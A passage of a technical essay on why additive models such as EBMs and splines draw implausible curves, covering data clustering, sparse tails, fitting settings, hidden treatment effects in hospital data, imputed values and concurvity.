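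However, the team examined this stretch because it looked wrong, and anyone who searches many stretches will find some unusual ones. The five curves have ten ends. If each end held 21 independent sites with a 42% chance of spreading, the probability of at least one end being this low would be about 1.4%. That is still small, so chance is a poor explanation as long as the sites are independent.

### When 21 sites count as five

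The few samples at extreme values may well not be independent. Sites close together share much of the same soil and undergo nearly the same shaking. Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, reports that soil properties are commonly correlated over 50 to 100 m. *Assessment of Empirical Lateral Spreading Displacement Models* describes four areas along the Avon River where the spreading reached from 100 m to over 600 m inland. Two sites 30 m apart in one of these areas would probably have moved together.

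The sites where the map shows groundwater less than 0.7 m down are probably clustered in a few patches, because the water surface usually changes gradually from place to place.

Medical and educational researchers face the same problem when they study patients from the same practice or students from the same class. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* warns that ignoring such groups makes P values too small. If members of a group are very similar, the effective sample size approaches the number of groups. For groups of m members, the usual correction is

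effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

where r is the correlation between the outcomes of two members of the same group. If r is 0, every case counts in full, and if r is 1, each group counts as one case.

Suppose the 21 sites form three patches of seven, and r is 0.5. The denominator is then 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4, so the 21 sites carry about as much information as five independent ones. The table shows the result for other correlations. For its last column, each patch has its own rate of spreading, which varies around 42% (a beta-binomial model).

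| Correlation within a patch | Effective number of sites | Chance that two or fewer of the 21 spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 0.14% |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 8.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 19.5% |

With r at 0.5, a result that looked like one in 700 becomes roughly one in 11, and chance is a reasonable explanation again.

The patch size and the correlation of 0.5 are both assumed, not measured. A correlation that high would be unusual in other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most are between 0 and 0.2 in practice, though the range is wide. Neighbouring plots of ground may well be more alike than students in a class.

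Larger groups can reduce the effective sample size as much as stronger correlations can. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* includes a similar hypothetical calculation for 536 participants in 12 groups of about 45. A correlation of only 0.1 within groups would reduce the effective sample size to about 100. If all 21 shallow sites in Christchurch lay in a single patch, even a modest correlation between them would leave little evidence about shallow groundwater in general. The data are public, so plotting the sites on a map would easily show whether they do.

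However, clustering can't explain every implausible tail. Hsiao and colleagues (2024) found that 83% of the training sites with shaking above 0.52 g had not spread. At least 119 sites were in that range. If they were independent and spread at the overall rate, the probability of so few spreading would be below one in a million. With patches of seven sites and a correlation of 0.5, it would still be well under 1%, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless the patches were much larger. The team points to location, since much of the ground that shook hardest is higher and farther from the river.

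Clustering also makes held-out data a weaker check on the model. Kumar gives the example of 200 soil soundings from five sites, split at random into 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each site then has about 32 soundings in the training set and 8 in the test set, and a test sounding may be only 20 to 50 m from one used in training. A high test score shows that the model can fill in gaps at familiar sites, but it is weak evidence that the model will predict well at a new one. Kumar recommends holding out whole sites instead.

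If the Christchurch split scattered neighbouring sites across the three sets, the four or five shallow validation sites would probably come from the same patches as the 21 shallow training sites and tend to have the same outcomes. They would then seem to confirm the groundwater dip even if it were an accident of those few patches.

### The missing soil type

Hsiao and colleagues suggest the count may also be low because something the model doesn't include, such as soil type, kept the shallow sites from spreading. Clay and other fine-grained soils are hard to liquefy, even when full of water. In the 2024 study, sites with fine-grained soil spread less often.

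Several studies have added soil measurements to models of this area, with mixed results. Rathje and Durante (2020), in *On the Use of Machine Learning Techniques to Predict Lateral Spreading Displacement*, raised accuracy from 88% to 91% on 1,702 sites. With the larger dataset, Durante and Rathje found that soil measurements improved predictions only for the largest movements, over 1 m. In the 2024 study, test accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.8%. Hsiao, Rathje and Kumar (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of CPT in Lateral Spreading Prediction Using Explainable AI*, used a neural network to compress each soil profile into a few numbers. Their accuracy was 79% without soil data and 83% with it.

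These figures provide little evidence about the 21 shallow sites, because soil type could determine the outcome at every one of them and still barely change the accuracy over thousands of sites.

In the 2025 study, the soil feature that mattered most described the ground between 1 and 3 m down. It had little effect on the predictions where groundwater was deep, which makes sense because soil above the water table does not liquefy. Where the water is less than 0.7 m down, that whole layer is wet, so whether it is sand or clay should matter a great deal. Soil type could plausibly explain the 2 in 21, though none of these studies reports what soil lies under the 21 sites. The 2024 study had soil profiles for all of its 6,505 sites, so it should be possible to check most of the 21.

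The soil explanation is compatible with clustering, because shared soil is a main reason neighbouring sites behave alike. If most of the 21 sites lie on a few patches of clay, the curve describes those patches correctly. The model would still underestimate the risk at a new site with equally shallow water but sandy soil.

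## How the fitting method decides the shape where data is thin

An EBM produced the dip in the Christchurch groundwater curve. A spline or a neural network trained on the same 21 shallow sites might have produced a smaller dip, or none. Many shapes are compatible with so few sites, and each method uses its own rules where the data doesn't settle the curve.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that models can predict equally well but have very different curves. They trained several additive models on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida to predict reoffending. In the spline model, risk rises strongly with the length of a defendant's stay in jail. In a model fitted with the fused lasso, which penalizes jumps, length of stay has no effect. The areas under the ROC curve were 74.3% and 74.2%, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either curve.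 Chang and colleagues think the spline's rise is over-confident, because few defendants had long stays.

### Twenty cases at the end of a curve

Suppose 6 of the 20 cases with the highest values of a feature have a yes outcome, compared with half of the many cases below them. If the true rate were still 50% for those 20 cases, there would be about a 6% chance of six or fewer yes outcomes. A curve that followed the 20 cases exactly would drop by 0.85 in log-odds, a little under two standard errors.

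Boosted trees can follow them closely. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, give the usual formula for the number that gradient boosting assigns to a leaf. For yes-or-no outcomes it becomes

leaf value = (observed yes cases − expected yes cases) / Σ p(1−p)

where p is the model's current probability for each case in the leaf. Here the value is (6 − 10)/(20 × 0.25) = −0.8. A leaf with 600 yes outcomes among 2,000 cases would also get −0.8, so the formula makes no allowance for a small leaf being less reliable.

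By default, an EBM classifier currently adds 1.5% of this value per tree, so 100 trees that single out these 20 cases would take the curve about three quarters of the way down. The number of cases does affect which split the algorithm chooses. Adding the full leaf value would reduce the total loss by about 1.6 for the 20 cases and 160 for the 2,000, so the algorithm tends to fit the larger group first.

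The fused lasso gives each feature value its own height and adds a penalty of λ times the absolute difference between neighbouring heights. If the neighbouring heights stay fixed and the loss is a sum over all cases, the penalty acts like adding λ to the last group's count of yes outcomes, until the group matches its neighbours. With a λ of 3, the fitted rate is (6 + 3)/20, or 45%. With a λ of 4 or more, it is 50%, and the drop disappears. For the group of 2,000, a λ of 3 would move the fitted rate only from 30% to 30.15%. The method therefore leaves well-populated stretches almost unchanged but flattens thin ones, which can remove a real drop as well as noise.

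Splines have a penalty too, but on bends. Their polynomial pieces usually have degree three at most, according to *Additive Models Explained (2025)*. One common version, the P-spline, has a coefficient θ for each of a series of points along the feature's range and penalizes

Σ (θₖ₊₂ − 2θₖ₊₁ + θₖ)²

The penalty is zero for coefficients of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and also for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because each set lies on a straight line. For 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.04. So if a curve is already rising where the data run thin, continuing at the same slope adds no penalty, and it takes a fair number of cases to bend the curve. In the example, where the curve is level before the last 20 cases, a spline would probably show a shallow downward bend that begins before the cases that caused it.

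Neural additive models usually build their curves from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and return a positive input unchanged. The resulting curves are made of connected straight segments. The network's weights affect long stretches of the curve, so training adjusts the same weights to fit both the last 20 cases and many others. How far the curve drops depends on the network's size, the penalties on its weights and how long training lasts.

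### Past the last case

The methods differ even more for a new case beyond the range of the training data. Suppose a fitted curve reaches the last training case at a height of 0.5, with a slope of 0.1 per unit and a second derivative of 0.04. The table shows the curve's height ten units further on under each method, ignoring the cubic's third-degree term.

| Method | How the curve continues | Height ten units on | Odds compared with the last case |
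|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Flat, at the level of the last leaf | 0.5 | The same |
| Fused lasso | Flat, at the last fitted height | 0.5 | The same |
| Natural cubic spline | Straight, with the last slope | 1.5 | 2.7 times as high |
| ReLU network | Straight after its last kink | 1.5 | 2.7 times as high |
| Ordinary cubic spline | With the last slope and curvature | 3.5 | 20 times as high |

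A tree's curve has no slope, so only the starting height applies in the first two rows. The ReLU row assumes that the last kink lies within the data. A network whose units level off, such as hyperbolic tangent units, would eventually give a flat tail as well.

Natural splines must be straight beyond their outermost knots, the points where the polynomial pieces join. This avoids the runaway curvature in the last row, but a straight line can also produce large errors. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model (2025)* traces one bad prediction in a model of California house prices to this rule. The case had an outlying value for average occupancy, and the straight extension of the occupancy curve contributed −13.78 to the prediction, while the other seven features together contributed 3.97.

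A flat tail can't do that, since its contribution never goes beyond the last fitted level. But if the true risk keeps rising, a flat tail will underestimate it, and if the last leaf has the wrong value, every case further out gets that wrong value. Mohr and Frochte, in *GB–KAN*, give unreliable behaviour outside the training range as one reason for boosting small spline-based networks instead of trees. They tested the boosted model on real datasets, whose true curves are unknown.

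### EBM settings that affect the tail

The tail of an EBM's curve also depends on the model's settings. With about 5,000 training cases, the default of 1,024 bins puts roughly five cases in each bin, so the last 20 cases fill four bins and the curve can have four different heights there. If half the cases are positive and each bin is fitted separately, each height has a standard error of about 0.9 in log-odds, compared with 0.45 for a single bin of 20 cases.

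Bins normally hold equal numbers of cases, but InterpretML offers other ways to place the cuts. Bins of equal width would work poorly for the Christchurch groundwater data, because about 420 of 1,024 bins would cover depths below 3.70 m, where the 2024 study had only 117 sites. The "winsorized" option also uses equal widths but places the outermost cuts according to the number of cases, so all cases past the last cut share one bin. Users can also list the cuts themselves, either to put all 20 cases in one bin or to combine them with some neighbouring cases.

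The minimum number of samples per leaf is 4 by default, so no tree can cut within the last four cases and the curve is flat across them. Raising the minimum to 20 would make the curve flat across the last 20 cases, and raising it to 100 would give them the same height as the 80 cases before them. If half of those 80 were yes outcomes, the shared rate would be 46%, instead of 30% for the last 20 alone. The setting has less effect in the middle of a curve, because successive trees can cut at different points and build a narrow step between them. InterpretML suggests trying values from 2 to 20 and notes that the setting seems to matter little on larger datasets, but that advice concerns accuracy, which the few cases in the tail barely affect.

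Trees have two leaves by default, so a few cases can shape the curve more easily at its ends than in the middle. One cut can separate the last 20 cases from the rest, but isolating 20 cases in the middle takes two cuts, and therefore two trees with opposite effects.

InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* explains that training begins with smoothing rounds, in which the software picks split points at random, and only afterwards searches for the best ones. The default is 75 smoothing rounds for classification and 500 for regression. Only 4 of the 1,023 split points would separate some or all of the last 20 cases from the rest, so if every split point is equally likely, 75 rounds would pick one of these 0.3 times on average. The tail therefore starts at about the same level as the curve next to it. The later search can still split off the tail, so smoothing delays the drop but doesn't rule it out.

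The software also offers an L2 penalty, which is off by default. In most boosting software, this penalty adds a constant to the denominator of the leaf formula. A constant of 10 would shrink a leaf value of −0.8 to −0.27 if the leaf held 20 cases, but only to −0.78 if it held 2,000. Of the settings described here, it targets small groups most directly, but InterpretML gives no guidance on it except that it needs investigation. Like smoothing, the penalty slows the drop but does not rule it out.

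The software averages 14 repeated fits, each of which holds out 15% of the data for validation. Each training set includes, on average, 17 of the 20 tail cases, so the fits mostly pick up the same chance pattern. Averaging smooths the edges of the steps but leaves most of the drop.

### A single outlier in insurance data

With a continuous outcome, even one case can distort a curve. In *Smoothness over variable regions with outlier outcome values*, a user of the software, eadains (2024), reported an example from French car insurance data. Most policies in the data have no losses and a few have enormous ones, and one of those few produced a tall spike in the curve. Raising the number of smoothing rounds from 200 to 2,000 and then 4,000 made the curve smoother but also seemed to pin it to the outlier.

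Holding out 75% of the data for validation removed the spike. One of the software's developers had suggested that the repeated fits were too similar, which is consistent with how often the outlier is used for training. It is in about 12 of the 14 training sets when 15% of the data is held out, and in three or four when 75% is held out. The developer was still puzzled, because three or four fits with a spike should leave a smaller spike in the average.

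Using the median of the repeated fits instead of the mean also worked well, even with the default share held out. This is surprising too, since most of those fits had trained on the outlier, but perhaps only a few developed a large spike. The average error on held-out data hardly changed, at 49.87 for the median and 49.92 for the mean. These results come from one user's experiments. Yes-or-no outcomes are less vulnerable to outliers, because a single case can shift the numerator of the leaf formula by at most 1.

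Anyone comparing EBMs from different years should also check the software version, because the default settings have changed several times. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, the default number of repeated fits went from 16 to 8 in 2021, back to 16 in January 2025, and to 14 that March. The March release also made two-leaf trees the default for classification.

### Nine algorithms on ten datasets

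Chang and colleagues made the first broad comparison of how the choice of algorithm affects a model's curves, as opposed to its accuracy. They trained nine kinds of additive model on ten datasets of 457 to 284,807 cases, mostly from medicine, finance and retail. For six of the datasets, they also tested how well eight of the methods recovered known curves.

| Method | Average ROC area (%) | Fidelity score |
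|---|---|---|
| EBM | 86.6 | 38.1 |
| XGBoost, limited to one split per tree | 86.6 | 52.2 |
| The same, with a random feature for each tree | 86.5 | Not tested |
| Cubic splines | 86.5 | 35.1 |
| Fused lasso | 86.4 | 53.8 |
| EBM that always picks the most useful feature | 86.2 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 85.3 | 20.3 |
| Logistic regression with a separate weight per bin | 85.2 | 19.0 |
| Logistic regression on each bin's average outcome | 83.5 | 1.1 |

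The top five methods are within about 0.2 points of one another in average ROC area. Full boosted trees, which can combine features, also scored 86.6.

The fidelity test used real features with simulated outcomes. The team trained an EBM, an XGBoost model, a spline model, a fused-lasso model and a logistic regression on the real data, then generated a new set of labels from each model's curves, which served as the truth. They trained the methods on each set of labels and measured how far the fitted curves were from the true ones. Methods did best on labels from their own kind of model. Splines fitted the smooth curves well and the fused lasso's stepped curves poorly, and the fused lasso did the reverse.

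The most important result for tails comes from a dataset of 24,508 intensive-care patients. With labels from the spline model, the true curve for systolic blood pressure was smooth, but the EBM and XGBoost learned an abrupt jump at 225, and there was also a drop at 175. The EBM trained on the real outcomes had sudden changes near the same two pressures, which the team attributes to doctors' treatment thresholds. However, the artificial labels contain no sudden treatment effect, so a jump at one of these pressures does not by itself show that treatment caused it.

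### What the fidelity scores measure

The scores are relative, with the worst method on each set of labels getting 0 and the best getting 100. A method's score for a dataset is its lowest across the five kinds of truth, so an average of 38.1 doesn't mean that an EBM gets 38% of a curve right. The scores also vary widely between datasets. The EBM scored 0 on the breast cancer data and 68.7 on the heart disease data, while splines scored 3.6 on pneumonia and 72.7 on the intensive-care data.

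They are even less informative about tails, because the team summed the distance between the curves over all the cases in a dataset. A tail with 0.4% of the cases, like the shallow groundwater sites, gets 0.4% of the weight, so a method could draw the curve badly there and still score well.

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods overall, partly because of criteria other than fidelity, such as how many features a model uses and whether it picks up sudden changes in the data. On fidelity alone, the fused lasso came first, and the EBM, which co-author Rich Caruana helped develop, was only slightly ahead of splines.

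The comparison includes none of the small datasets common in research on splines. The team acknowledges that a preference for smooth curves might make up for the lack of cases in such datasets. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in thin data. Two of the ten datasets do have fewer than 600 cases. On the smaller one, the ROC area was 86.9% for plain logistic regression, 86.7% for splines and 85.5% for the EBM, but the figures varied by more than five points between runs.

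The EBM in the study also predates smoothing rounds and greedy steps. Greedy steps may matter for rare groups, since a rare category is also a bin with little data. In census data on income, the fully greedy EBM had a 5% higher loss than the standard one overall, but a 19% higher loss for the 271 people in the "other" race category. Today's default mixes greedy and cyclic steps, so it may behave somewhere between the two.

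### Comparisons since 2025

More recent studies add evidence that additive models can recover known curves when data are plentiful, but they do little to show which method to trust in a tail with few data points.

*neuralGAM (2025)* compares a neural additive model with a spline-based one on simulated data with three features. Both recovered the general shapes, and the neural model was closer on two of the three. *Neural Additive Experts (2026)* finds that a neural additive model recovers a known curve accurately only when the simulated data are additive. *Automatic knot selection in smooth additive models (2026)* tests three spline methods with 300 to 800 cases, fewer than in most of the 2021 study's datasets. One method had prediction errors about ten times larger than the other two, so spline methods can differ greatly. But the simulated features are spread evenly over their range, so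 the data doesn't thin out at the ends of these curves.

One of the simulated features in InterpretML's demonstration has a thin tail. It follows an exponential distribution, with many small values and few large ones, and its true effect is a squared curve. Judging by the plots, the EBM recovered the shapes, but it was trained on 40,000 cases with ten times the default number of smoothing rounds and an extra penalty, so this is close to a best case.

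In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) analyse a modified EBM that takes a moving average of its trees instead of a sum. They prove that its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), the best possible rate for additive models whose curves have limited steepness. Eight times as much data would cut the error to a quarter. This is an average, and the error in a tail with few cases can be much larger.

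Comparisons of accuracy can mislead if the software isn't working as intended. Salvadé and Hillel tested six kinds of additive model, along with linear or logistic regression, on 11 real datasets. In predicting the strength of concrete, a popular spline package, mgcv, had a mean squared error of 113.0, far worse than the EBM's 28.2. But linear regression scored 112.9 on the same data, and its scores were nearly identical to mgcv's on several other datasets. The spline model had apparently fitted something close to straight lines, so the result is weak evidence of how well splines can perform. Chang and colleagues had tried the same package and replaced it after it proved unstable on two datasets.

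In the study closest to the problem of missing data, *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed whole regions from regression datasets, trained models on the rest and tested them in the gaps. Their spline-based additive model, which includes pairwise terms, lost less accuracy there than LightGBM, a standard boosted-tree program, on 18 of 22 datasets. The average advantage was 0.247 in R², the share of variance explained, with a 95% interval from 0.048 to 0.488. Two datasets account for more than half of that average, and the median advantage was 0.12.

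This favours splines over trees for filling gaps, but it can't be applied directly to an EBM's tails. LightGBM's disadvantage may come from mixing features within a tree rather than from its steps. The gaps were also inside the data's range, with cases on every side to guide the curve, whereas a tail has cases on only one side. Even within that range, the team's fitted splines sometimes bend sharply where there are no cases, as in the curve for superplasticizer, an additive that makes concrete flow more easily.

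## Implausible curves caused by treatment, missing values and omitted variables

More cases would settle many of the curve shapes that depend on the fitting method because data are sparse. Some reversals would remain however many cases researchers added, because they come from how doctors treated patients, how staff recorded measurements, or variables that nobody recorded.

### How treatment turns a rising risk into a falling one

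Suppose a blood test has four levels, and untreated patients at these levels have risk scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A treatment lowers the score by 3. Doctors treat nobody at the two lowest levels, half the patients at the third and everyone at the fourth.

| Level | Score without treatment | Share who get the treatment | Average score in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 0 | 2 |
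| Third | 3 | 50% | 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Fourth | 4 | 100% | 4 − 3 = 1 |

The untreated risk rises with each level, but the observed risk peaks at the second level and then falls, until the sickest patients look as safe as the healthiest. With ten times as many patients, the four observed risks would be the same, but the confidence band would be narrower.

(The 1.5 is a plain average of scores. A model of a yes-or-no outcome matches the average probability instead, which changes only the third number, since no other level mixes treated and untreated patients. With an intercept of −5 it would be about 2.3. The peak would then move to the third level, but the curve would still fall after it.)

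If the dataset records who got the treatment, an additive model can recover the original curve. Treated and untreated patients at the third level differ by 3, so the model learns a contribution of −3 for the treatment, and the fourth level must then contribute 4 to give the observed score of 1. This works only because doctors treated only some of the patients at the third level. If they had treated everyone at the fourth level and nobody else, no amount of data could show whether the low score there was due to the level or the treatment.

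The recovery also assumes that the treated half of the third level was no sicker than the untreated half. If doctors treated the sicker patients, the treatment will look less effective than it is, and the curve will be too low at the fourth level. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns that adding such variables as ordinary features may not be enough, partly because a treatment can be a step between a feature and the outcome.

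### Creatinine and sodium in hospital records

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of pattern in real records. They trained EBMs to predict death, using the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues had used and three versions of MIMIC, the intensive-care database from Boston. The three versions cover 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays.

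Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, so a high level is a bad sign. APACHE II, a standard severity score, assigns more risk as creatinine rises. In the newest MIMIC data, however, risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and falls sharply above that. In the same data, doctors' use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rises sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL.

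For sodium, the risk is low in the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L and rises on both sides, as doctors would expect. But above 150 the risk falls, and patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. This fall coincides with greater use of water and electrolytes to correct the imbalance.

The sodium pattern appears in all three MIMIC datasets, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. But all three come from one hospital system and could reflect that system's practices. The evidence for creatinine is broader, because the pneumonia data come from 78 hospitals and also show a fall when creatinine is above 5 mg/dL.

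Whether treatment causes these falls is less certain. The records show that doctors treat more at the levels where the risk drops, but patients at those levels may also differ in other ways. Patients with very high creatinine might often have lived with kidney failure for years and be otherwise stable, while those with a moderate rise might be very ill, with kidneys that have just begun to fail. In that case the omitted variable would be the type of kidney disease. The team sees in the curve an opportunity to give dialysis to more patients with moderate levels, but this might then not help them.

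Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing causation would require prospective studies in a variety of medical settings. They add that intensive-care data may not represent other patients, and that some of the jumps may reflect sparse data. Their confidence bands, from 100 repeated fits, help identify the jumps that do.

The curves also change over time. In the oldest MIMIC data, risk climbs steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another waste product, rises from 20 to 35 mg/dL, but in the newest data this rise has only a small effect. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 have also smoothed out, although one at 80 remains. Human biology did not change over these decades, so the older curves must also have reflected something else, such as the care patients received or the kinds of patients the hospital admitted.

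### Valleys and peaks

Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases to see which curve shapes treatment can produce. They combined two ways of following a treatment threshold, strictly or loosely, with four kinds of benefit: the treatment could flatten the risk, cap it, lower the measured substance itself, or help everyone equally.

When the simulated doctors followed a treatment threshold strictly, the curve could jump at that point. If the threshold was too high, for example, the risk kept rising past the level where treatment would have started to help, then dropped abruptly. When the doctors followed the threshold loosely, the curve rose to a peak and then fell more gradually, as in the worked example.

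The team's rule of thumb is that a valley in a risk curve usually marks a healthy range, with higher risk on either side. A peak followed by a fall suggests hidden treatment, because risk should rarely be highest at a middling value. The team's automatic search for reversals therefore reports only peaks. The creatinine curve in the pneumonia data has both a valley around 1 mg/dL and a peak around 3.5 mg/dL.

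The simulations rely on a simplified model of how doctors decide, as the team acknowledges. They show that treatment can produce a peak, but a peak can have other causes. The Christchurch groundwater curve also turns down at its most dangerous end, and medical treatment can't explain that. A peak is therefore a good reason to look up what happened to the patients whose values lie beyond it.

A feature with several treatment thresholds should have a saw-toothed curve, because risk rises towards each threshold and drops just past it, where more patients get stronger treatment. Chang and colleagues also found dips in their EBM's blood-pressure curve at 175, 200 and 225, which fit this shape. These dips are weaker evidence of treatment effects than the sodium curve, because the researchers show no treatment records and saw similar changes in their test with artificial labels.

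### The asthma rule

The worry about hidden treatment goes back to a mid-1990s project to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. One of its methods learned if-then rules. According to Caruana and colleagues, one rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but when the team asked them about the rule, they thought it was probably a true pattern. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors reasoned that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals admit them quickly, sometimes straight to intensive care, and treat them aggressively.

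The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided against using it on patients. Although they knew ways to correct it for asthma, they worried that it might have learned similar patterns they couldn't see, such as a lower risk for pregnant women. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk but let them change that weight directly.

This mistake was easy to make because all the patients in the data were treated in hospital. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) trained and tested rules on 14,199 pneumonia patients. At one setting, the rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of these died. That is about 1%, the rate the project's clinicians were aiming for, but it is the death rate with hospital care. The paper lists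 as a limitation its assumption that patients who rarely die in hospital would do as well at home, an assumption that fails for asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again in their additive model, along with lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Lengerich and colleagues reported that the odds of dying are 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

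Better treatment is a plausible explanation for the asthma effect, but it rests on the doctors' judgement because none of the model's 46 features records a treatment. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which removes the effect to demonstrate an editing tool, says only that earlier and more intensive care could be the reason. Admission decisions might also contribute. If doctors admit people with asthma when their pneumonia is milder than that of other patients they admit, the asthma patients in hospital will be less ill on average and die less often, even if their treatment is no better.

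*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) says that adding the missing treatment variable and retraining would probably reverse the asthma term. This would require enough variation in treatment. If nearly all asthma patients received aggressive care, the model would have to estimate the effect of that care from patients without asthma, which assumes the effect is the same for both groups.

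### Missing and misrecorded values

Missing values can also distort a curve. The drop described earlier, at a PF ratio of 332, occurs where researchers had filled in missing values with the average. The PF ratio measures blood oxygen, and a higher ratio is better. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, the EBM and the fused lasso both reproduce this narrow drop. The spline cannot, so its curve bends over the whole range from 300 to 600 and underestimates the risk there.

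Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, explain why the filled-in patients have such a low risk. Clinicians can pinch a fingertip and watch how fast the colour returns. If it returns quickly, they assume the ratio is normal and do not measure it. About 60% of patients have no measurement, and most of them probably belong near 1,000, at the healthy end. Filling in the average moved them to the middle of the curve. (The team gives the average as 323.6, not 332.)

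Filling in the same ratio for 60% of a dataset of 24,508 patients gives about 14,700 people that value. If another 100 patients really had a ratio close to it, they would make up less than 1% of the bin, and the model would give them nearly the same low score as the healthy majority. More data would not help, because the filled-in share would stay the same.

More elaborate ways of filling in missing values can do more harm. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that estimate a missing value from the patient's other measurements. Both gave the healthy patients ratios spread from 0 to 800, well below 1,000. This lowered the predicted risk for many patients with poor lungs, without a conspicuous drop in the curve that would have revealed the problem.

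In the pneumonia data, staff or researchers entered a heart rate of 0 for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or not measured, so there are no recorded rates between 38 and 125. The EBM assigns a contribution of −0.04 to a rate of 0 but +0.22 to the whole empty range, a level carried over from the abnormal rates on either side. Recording a new patient's heart rate as 80 instead of 0 would therefore multiply the predicted odds of death by about 1.3. Collecting more records in the same way would leave the gap empty. The fault does no harm as long as future records also use 0 for normal rates.

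Recording habits can also distort the end of a curve. The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) notes that staff sometimes enter 3 or 15 for heavily sedated patients whom they cannot assess. If many patients with a false 3 are healthier than the score implies, the estimated risk at 3 will be too low, and the curve may turn down where it should be highest.

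*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) found a similar problem by having clinicians rank groups of intensive-care patients by risk and comparing the ranking with actual deaths. For some groups with coma scores below 13, the clinicians expected a higher risk than the data showed. The researchers traced this to an omitted variable, whether the patient had a breathing tube. Mortality was much lower among patients with a tube, at 0.19. Doctors usually sedate these patients, so a low score may reflect the drugs rather than a brain injury.

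### When two curves offset each other

Features in the model can also distort one another's curves. For example, two blood tests might always give the same result in the training patients, with only the first affecting the score.

| Result of both tests | Correct curves, first + second | Another pair of curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

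Both pairs of curves fit the data perfectly, but in the last column the first curve is twice as steep as it should be and the second falls to compensate. That pair gives wrong scores when a new patient's two results differ. For results of 1 and 3, the correct curves give a score of 1, while the other pair gives 2 − 3 = −1.

Statisticians call this problem concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) defines perfect concurvity as the existence of a set of curves, not all zero, that add up to the same constant for every case in the data. Here, a curve that rises by 1 per unit in the first test and a curve that falls by 1 per unit in the second always cancel, so adding any multiple of that pair to the model leaves every prediction on the training data unchanged.

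More data can't separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features, and if the correlation is strong but imperfect, separating them takes much more data than usual. In a linear model with two features whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated slope is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. That factor is about 5 for a correlation of 0.9 and 50 for 0.99, so at 0.99 the model needs about 50 times as much data as it would with uncorrelated features to estimate the slopes equally precisely.

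Checking the features for correlation doesn't always reveal the problem. Siems and colleagues drew one feature from a bell curve centred on zero and used its absolute value as the second. The two features have no linear correlation, but their contributions in a trained neural additive model had a correlation of 0.92. Body temperature and its distance from normal would be a similar pair.

They also trained neural additive models on California house prices from 60 random starting points. The contributions of two features, the number of households in an area and its population, largely cancelled each other out. When the team added a penalty on correlation between contributions, both curves became nearly flat, and the typical prediction error rose by about 10%. A specialist who looked at only one of the original curves would have tried to explain an effect that the other curve mostly removed.

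An EBM is trained in small steps, which tend to split a shared effect between related features, so large opposing curves should be less common in EBMs but are still possible. The pneumonia model is a likely place for them, because it includes both individual diseases and the number of diseases a patient has. If asthma counts towards that number, both curves contribute to an asthma patient's score. With, say, +0.3 from the extra disease and −0.2 from asthma, the net effect would be +0.1, and the negative asthma term would mean only that asthma is less dangerous than the average disease on the list. This can't fully explain why asthma looks protective, since the rule from the 1990s compared asthma patients with pneumonia patients in general, but it could make the asthma term look more protective than asthma is in the data.

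### Three verdicts on an implausible stretch

After finding the cause of an implausible stretch of a curve, an analyst can draw one of three conclusions, which differ in what would happen to that stretch under new conditions.

| Verdict | With more data of the same kind | If treatment or recording changed |
|---|---|---|
| False in the data | It fades | There was no real pattern to change |
| True in the data but misleading for the intended use | It stays | It may change or disappear |
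| True of the process | It stays | It stays |

In the pneumonia model, predicted risk falls slightly after age 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting because the data contain very few patients that old, so the drop is probably not real. The model also predicts somewhat higher risk for patients with a body temperature below 36 °C. A dangerously low temperature is probably a real feature of severe illness, although a doctor who expected only fever to matter would see this part of the curve as reversed.

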